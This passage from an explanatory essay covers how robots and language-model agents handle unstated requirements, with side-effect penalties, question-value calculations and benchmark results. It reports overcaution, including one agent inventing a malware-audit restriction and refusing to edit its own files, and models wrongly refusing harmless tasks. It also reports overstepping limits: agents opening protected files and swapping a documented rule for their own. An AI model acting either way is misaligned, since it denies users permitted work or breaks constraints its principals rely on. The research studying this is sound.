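The extra reward functions were random, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Nobody had to think of the vase in advance, but random functions also contain no information about which objects the owner values. The method penalises gains in ability as well as losses, partly so that the robot has no incentive to disable its off switch. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains can hinder desirable changes more than penalising losses alone. For example, the robot could be penalised for mending a broken vase.

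Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method scales to complex environments. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents in evaluations. An exception is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which adapts Turner's penalty to such agents and adjusts its strength as they act, because too much conservatism "paralyzes the agent".

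### The cost in learning

A learner that refuses to rule out any feature also learns more slowly. If it considers six features with five possible weights each, it must choose among 5⁶ = 15,625 reward functions. If the owner named one feature and the learner gives the others zero weight, only five reward functions remain. With well-chosen yes-or-no questions and truthful answers, finding the right one could take 14 answers in the first case and three in the second.

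The shortcut works only if the right reward function is among the five. If the vase matters too, the learner won't find the right function no matter how many answers it gets. But keeping the vase as a second feature raises the number of candidate functions only to 25. Most of the extra work comes from keeping every feature, so it is practical for a learner to protect a few likely concerns. The coffee-carrying robot that Hwang and colleagues trained also needed far more demonstrations when its method marked nothing as irrelevant.

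Coincidences can also mislead a learner that keeps irrelevant features. Suppose an owner demonstrates three deliveries to a robot, and five details of each, such as which hand holds the box, vary at random between two options. Each detail has a one in four chance of being the same every time. The chance that at least one of the five is the same every time is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, and the robot may mistake that detail for a preference. After ten deliveries, the chance is about 1%. More deliveries won't help if the pattern has a cause, for example if the owner avoids heavy boxes and all the heavy ones are blue.

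The false weights on carpets and batteries in Alice's rooms arose in a similar way. In the apple room, the robot that Shah and colleagues tested also learned to value carrying an apple, although Alice only wanted apples in the basket. That weight was small enough that the robot still put the apples there.

### Excess caution in language-model agents

An agent that adds a restriction nobody asked for does less than the user wanted, while one that rewrites a whole letter when asked to correct the date does more, perhaps because nobody told it to leave the rest alone. Users may describe both as doing something they didn't ask for, but the causes are opposite. Telling both agents that "nothing else matters" would let the first finish the task but encourage the second to change even more.

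*1GC-7RC* (2026) tests AI agents on seven research tasks, all run on one graphics card. In preliminary runs, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes invented a restriction by treating its own workspace files as untrusted code that needed a malware audit. It refused to modify them and so made no progress. The researchers then told every agent that the files belonged to it. This was fair to all the agents, but the final results don't measure how often they would have invented the restriction without being told this.

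Refusals of harmless tasks are easier to count. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) gave seven models ordinary agent tasks, after inserting between zero and 20 examples of refusals into the conversation. These are the percentages of tasks that the models wrongly refused:

| Model | No earlier refusals | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 9.2 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
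| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemma4-4B | 15.7 | 20.4 | 20.8 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Without earlier refusals, six of the seven models refused fewer than 1% of the tasks. Most models carried their caution about one request over to later requests that didn't need it.

A refusal rate doesn't show why a model refused, and some refusals have nothing to do with what the instructor left unsaid. In an example from *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), a model declines to explain the history of the Taliban because it reacts to the name in the request. Developers can train models to avoid needless refusals, whatever the cause. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), the judge that scores agents during training penalises refusals of harmless tasks and favours helping in borderline cases.

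Needless questions are a milder form of excess caution. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were about no requirement. Some of the questions about stated requirements were probably welcome, because some users had asked to review the work before the agent acted. But agents also asked questions in 16% of the cases where the user had told them to go ahead.

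Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, examined whether instructions could prevent needless questions. They made a second version of each of 112 data-science tasks, leaving out either the quantity to predict or the scoring rule. Five agents could each ask one question before starting a task. A prompt that encouraged questions led agents to ask them on the original, complete tasks too. In the tasks about the quantity to predict, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's needless questions were about style. In the tasks about the scoring rule, 85% of Gemini 3 Flash's needless questions were requests for help that the rules didn't allow.

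A prompt that discouraged questions also suppressed useful ones. Under that prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing scoring rule, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in only 5% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on the other set, where it asked for 94% of the missing quantities and asked nothing when tasks were complete. But no combination of agent and prompt worked well on both sets, so the prompts mostly changed how readily agents asked, not how well they recognised when a question was necessary.

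Despite these results, agents ask too many questions less often than they ask too few. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), assistants scored an average of 24.2% for asking clarifying questions, and 12 older models scored below 10%. Four of the newest, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%. In *PersonaCUABench*, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of the tasks that involved finding information. However, a model that asks more often has more chances to ask unnecessary questions.

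### Why researchers measure this error less often

The penalty in the errand is one point for a detour and 50 for a broken vase, so 50 detours around worthless cartons do as much harm as one breakage. Those detours take 500 seconds of the owner's time in total, but the owner may never notice, because each one takes only ten seconds and, unlike a broken vase, leaves no trace.

Many tests share this blind spot because every case in them contains a hidden constraint, as with the impossible requests that Wu and colleagues collected. *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long tasks, does count needless questions, but it marks a question as unnecessary if the prompt already contains the answer. It could therefore miss a needless question about a detail the user neither mentioned nor cared about.

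A fairer test includes cases where the agent should go ahead. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, built 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail. In one version of each pair the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent earns a point only if it handles both correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and a random choice that ignores the task scores at most 25%. These are results for three of the 17 models, with the average for all of them:

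| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should hold back | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Most models acted too readily. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one that did better at holding back than at acting, and it almost tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro overall, though the two made different mistakes. The first column overstates excess caution because an agent can also fail to act through lack of skill.

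### Is caution easier to undo?

The usual defence of excess caution is that people can correct it. Turner and colleagues describe robot design as a repeated exchange in which designers give the robot an objective, watch what it does and revise the objective. If the robot has left the box behind to save a carton, the owner can explain that the carton is rubbish, but an explanation comes too late if the robot has already broken an heirloom.

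This can justify a lot of caution. By the earlier rule for when to protect a feature, a robot with no detour should leave the box if there is more than an 18% chance that the object in the way matters as much as the vase. If the owner will notice the robot waiting and resolve the question within ten seconds, the robot loses only one point by waiting, so it should wait if that chance is above about 2%.

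The defence depends on somebody noticing the unnecessary caution. An owner can correct the robot after seeing it wait beside a carton, but detours that the owner never sees will continue for years. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example if the last seat on a flight sells while an agent waits for permission.

Stopping halfway can be worse than finishing or never starting. Liu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some agents cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat and stopped, which left the user with no flight. A careful agent would have checked for seats before cancelling.

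In some situations, doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot driving a car along a winding road, where it will crash if it stops steering. A penalty that compares each action with doing nothing would then use the crash as its baseline. The robot could spill coffee all over the car without penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

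## What should a learner do when it cannot tell the two apart?

A learner can often avoid choosing between ignoring a feature and protecting it by asking the instructor. The old jug shows when this is worthwhile, because the owner's silence leaves a 29% chance that it matters. Suppose that breaking it now loses 50 points if it is an heirloom, and that protecting it costs 10 points, perhaps because the robot must first carry it to another room. These are the average losses for each response:

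- **Ignore the jug:** 0.29 × 50 = 14.5 points.
- **Protect the jug:** 10 points.
- **Ask about the jug:** the price of the question plus 0.29 × 10 = 2.9 points, because the robot then protects the jug only if the owner says that it matters.

Asking is best if it loses the robot less than about 7.1 points, which is about 71 seconds of the owner's time at the errand's rate of 0.1 points per second. If a detour that loses one point would protect the jug, the robot should ask only if asking loses less than about 0.7 points, or seven seconds. Otherwise it should take the detour without asking.

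### What is a question worth?

Let p be the posterior, L the loss if the feature matters and the learner ignores it, and c the cost of protecting it, where c is smaller than L. Then

value of a true answer = min(c, pL) − pc

The first term is the average loss if the learner acts on its best guess, and the second is the average loss if it knows the answer. With a loss of 50 and a protection cost of 10, three objects compare as follows:

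| Object | Posterior | Ignore | Protect | Ask, not counting the question | Most the question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty carton | 0.02 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Old jug | 0.29 | 14.5 | 10 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | 49.0 | 10 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

The vase is far more likely to matter than the jug, but asking about it is nearly worthless because the owner will almost always say yes. With these penalties, asking is most valuable (8 points) at a posterior of 0.2, where ignoring the object and protecting it have the same expected loss.

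The robot can also use one answer on many errands. If it will pass the jug ten times, taking a one-point detour each time loses 10 points, and a single question is again worth up to 7.1 points.

These figures assume that the owner answers accurately. If owners who care about the jug say "go ahead" one time in ten because they are thinking of a different jug, the value of asking falls from 7.1 to about 5.9 points.

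Instructors can also say more. Suppose owners who care about such a jug mention it nine times in ten instead of one time in twenty, and the robot knows this. With a prior of 0.30, the owner mentions the jug on 27% of errands, and the robot gives up 10 points to protect it. On the rest, silence lowers the probability that the owner cares to 0.04, so the robot can ignore the jug at an average loss of about 2 points. The average loss over all errands is 4.2 points, compared with 10 when owners rarely mention the jug.

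This saving requires effort from the owner, who must mention every such object that the robot might pass, including many that it will never go near. If the robot asks instead, it can wait until its plan would endanger a particular object.

### Choosing what to ask about

A house contains too many objects for a robot to ask about each one. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) shows how a robot could ask only about features that might affect its plan.

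The robot sorts features into those it knows it may change, those it knows it must not change, and those it is unsure about. It leaves the third group alone until the user gives permission. It therefore acts as if the user had taken those features for granted, but does not conclude that they matter.

In their example, a user asks a robot to turn off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. These are the robot's best plans, from fastest to slowest:

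| Plan | Unknown features it would change |
|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | Carpet (it gets dirty) |
| Move the first box out of the way | First box, inner door |
| Move the second box out of the way | Second box, inner door |
| Walk around all the boxes | Inner door |

To find these plans, the robot first supposes that the user would permit everything. The best plan then crosses the carpet, so the carpet may be worth asking about. Next it supposes that the carpet is off limits, in which case it would move the first box and open the inner door. It continues until it finds no new features. The room also contains a third box and another door, but the robot never asks about them because no answer would lead it to change either.

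Zhang and colleagues then let the robot ask the user one question about a limited number of features. For each possible question, the robot works out its maximum regret, meaning the most it could lose by asking that question instead of a better one. It asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose the user has already allowed the robot to open the inner door, so it can walk around the boxes. Using invented numbers, crossing the carpet would save 10 seconds, moving the first box would save 6, and moving the second would save 4. The robot may ask about only one of these. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user refuses but would have let it move the first box, which loses 6 seconds. If it asks about either box, the worst case is that the user refuses but would have let it cross the carpet, which loses 10. The robot therefore asks about the carpet.

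This rule doesn't need any probabilities, which helps a robot that has no idea what its user wants. But a robot that does have some idea may waste its question by following the rule. If there is a 1% chance that the user would accept a dirty carpet and a 90% chance that they would let the robot move the first box, the robot would still ask about the carpet, even though that saves an average of 0.1 seconds and asking about the box saves 5.4.

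### When no plan is known to be safe

Two years later, the same researchers brought in probabilities in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020). They considered a robot that has no permitted way to do its task. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or shows that none exists, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible.

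One of their examples can be restated with household objects in place of its abstract features. Both routes to the box require the robot to open a study door, and there is a 50% chance that the owner would allow this. One route also requires moving the jug, and the other requires crossing a white rug. For each of these, there is a 60% chance that the owner would allow it.

A robot that asks about the door first needs 1.7 questions on average, because half the time the owner says no and the search is over. If the owner says yes, the robot asks about the jug, and then about the rug if it has to. Starting with the jug takes 2.24 questions on average, even though the owner is more likely to say yes to that question.

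Working out the best order of questions becomes impractical when there are many features. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep track of which permissions each plan needs and which combinations of refusals would rule out every plan, and use both to choose the next question. In their tests, this method needed close to the fewest possible questions and took much less computation.

Both methods guarantee that the robot never changes a listed feature without permission, if its model of the room is right. But both ignore how small a risk is. If the carton is on the list and in the way, the robot will ask about it even when there is only a 2% chance that the carton matters and the question is worth just 0.8 points. Like the robot that learned from Alice's room, these robots also need a list of features from their designers.

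### Requirements the user does not know about

A language-model agent doesn't need such a list, because it can look for requirements by reading files and running programs. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) examined how much this could add to what users say. In 56 of 100 sessions randomly sampled from a collection of real conversations between users and coding agents, the first instruction left out something important that later proved necessary.

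Annotators then judged whether the agent could have worked out each useful requirement before the user stated it, and thought it could have for about 52% of them. Fewer may have been obvious at the start, because the annotators counted everything that had happened before the user stated the requirement, including errors that had already appeared, and the sessions averaged 17 user messages.

Some of these omissions have neither explanation. In an example from the paper, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner tells the agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, with only the confirmation lost, so a simple retry will charge customers twice. The owner cares about double charges but didn't mention them because they had no idea their request would cause them.

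Asking the owner may not help here. If the agent asks whether a timed-out payment could already have gone through, the owner will probably say no. The calculation for the jug assumed that the owner knows the answer, but the agent has to find this one in the logs.

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each has five requirements that the agent can discover from the project, and the user's first instruction covers at most two of them. The agent may question a simulated user, who knows only part of what the task requires. One version of the agent's prompt presents the instruction as the complete specification and tells the agent to infer nothing more, which amounts to the indifference reading. Another tells it to treat the instruction as evidence, inspect the project and decide for itself what to deliver. These are the percentages of requirements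 that four of the 12 models met in their first delivery:

| Model | Partial instruction, taken as complete | Partial instruction, taken as evidence | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.9 | 48.8 | 88.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 34.7 | 68.8 | 92.2 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 47.5 | 69.4 | 94.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 50.3 | 66.3 | 94.4 |

All eight of the stronger models did better, by 16 to 34 points, when they treated the instruction as evidence. The share of tasks in which they met all five requirements was still 53 to 67 points lower than with the full instruction.

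Every requirement the instruction left out was necessary, so this test, like others built around hidden requirements, does not show how often agents would do too much when nothing is missing.

Looking at the evidence was not enough either. Liu and colleagues sorted 100 failed attempts by main cause. In 25, the agent had replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In another 21, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but never fixed it. Three models also tried planning before starting work, but none completed more tasks, often because they stopped exploring too early.

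Complaints from the user helped more. After each failed delivery, the simulated user described one visible consequence, such as a customer being charged twice. The stronger models fixed between 37% and 59% of these problems in their next delivery, but they met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before the user complained about them.

### Do agents ask when it matters?

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), also from October, compares the effects of leaving different parts of an instruction unclear. It adapts 48 computer tasks, such as writing a sales report or setting permissions on a shared folder. Each task has a full version and six others, in which the goal, the context (such as which data source is authoritative) or the restrictions are either ambiguous or missing.

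They ran five models in four harnesses, which are programs that give a model its tools and carry out its actions. They tried everything three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. In every version, they judged the agent by the restrictions in the full version, whether or not it had seen them.

| What was unclear | Completed the work | Kept to the restrictions | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | – |
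| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 15.6% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 5.8% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

Agents asked questions most often when they did not know what to produce and least often when they did not know what to avoid. An agent without a goal can't make much progress, so it has a reason to stop and ask. An agent that is missing a restriction can finish the job without noticing anything wrong, as when the robot delivers the box but breaks the vase.

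The 4.7% in the last row overstates the case that agents read silence as permission. In Huang and colleagues' example of a scheduling task, the full version forbids the agent to open certain protected files, and the tool descriptions warn that the files are private and unnecessary. The version with missing restrictions drops the ban and the warnings, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", which invites it to open those files. A careful human assistant might well have opened them too. The version with ambiguous restrictions is a little fairer because it still forbids clearly secret material, but its tool descriptions also present the files as part of the job.

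Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the full version. When the goal was missing, this raised the share of runs that completed the work within the restrictions from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the restrictions were missing, the share rose only from 0% to 3.2%.

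Questions about restrictions can still be useful, but the gain is small because agents asked in too few of the runs with missing restrictions. By this estimate, about 65% of the runs in which they did ask would have succeeded. The estimate optimistically assumes that one question would lead the user to supply everything that was missing.

How often an agent asks depends on its harness as well as its model. Across the six unclear versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. A developer may therefore be able to change how often an agent asks without retraining the model.

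### Can instructors just say everything?

Huang and colleagues advise users to state restrictions and goals before anything else. Their results support this, since agents kept to the restrictions in 98.7% of runs when the instruction stated them explicitly. A natural next step would be to state every requirement, so that an agent could safely assume that anything unmentioned doesn't matter to the user.

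Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested how far this works for developers, who write one prompt for many users. For each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products, they collected 20 plausible requirements that at least one of three annotators considered important. They then wrote prompts that stated only some of the requirements and checked how often the outputs met each one.

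In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for matters of format, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Training could have taught the models to start with a summary whoever is asking, so they may not have been reasoning about what was left unsaid.

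A model's habit of meeting unstated requirements is not very dependable. When a prompt left a requirement out, the model's success at meeting it varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as when the prompt stated it. Updates to a model could also remove a habit without warning. For example, when the prompt did not ask for skimmable text, outputs from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were 48% less likely to be easy to skim than those from the May version. Large drops after an update were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

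Stating every requirement also caused failures. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when the prompt stated it alone. When a prompt stated 19 together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3 70B. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but models met others less often without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

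These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better. The stronger models that Liu and colleagues tested met between 84% and 94% of the requirements when the instruction stated all five, but five is a much shorter list, and the tasks were different. So there is good evidence for stating a few important restrictions, but weaker evidence about how long the list can be before it does harm with current models.

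Stating the obvious can mislead a human listener, as in the story of John and the cashier. With these models it causes a different problem, because each added requirement makes them less likely to follow the others. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out requirements that a model already meets. They built a program that tries different selections of requirements and keeps the one that works best. On Llama 3.3 70B, it raised average success by 3.8 percentage points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

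Developers did not seem good at making this selection themselves. Models met 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts without being told, so developers had probably written down many that were unnecessary. But the program needs an automatic check for every requirement, including the ones it leaves out. Someone must think of them all beforehand, and the checks have to run again whenever the model changes.

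An owner giving instructions to a household robot can follow the same principle without a program. The robot probably already knows not to break vases, so a reminder adds little. But it can't guess that the old jug belonged to the owner's grandmother. Telling it once will protect the jug on every later errand, if the robot remembers.
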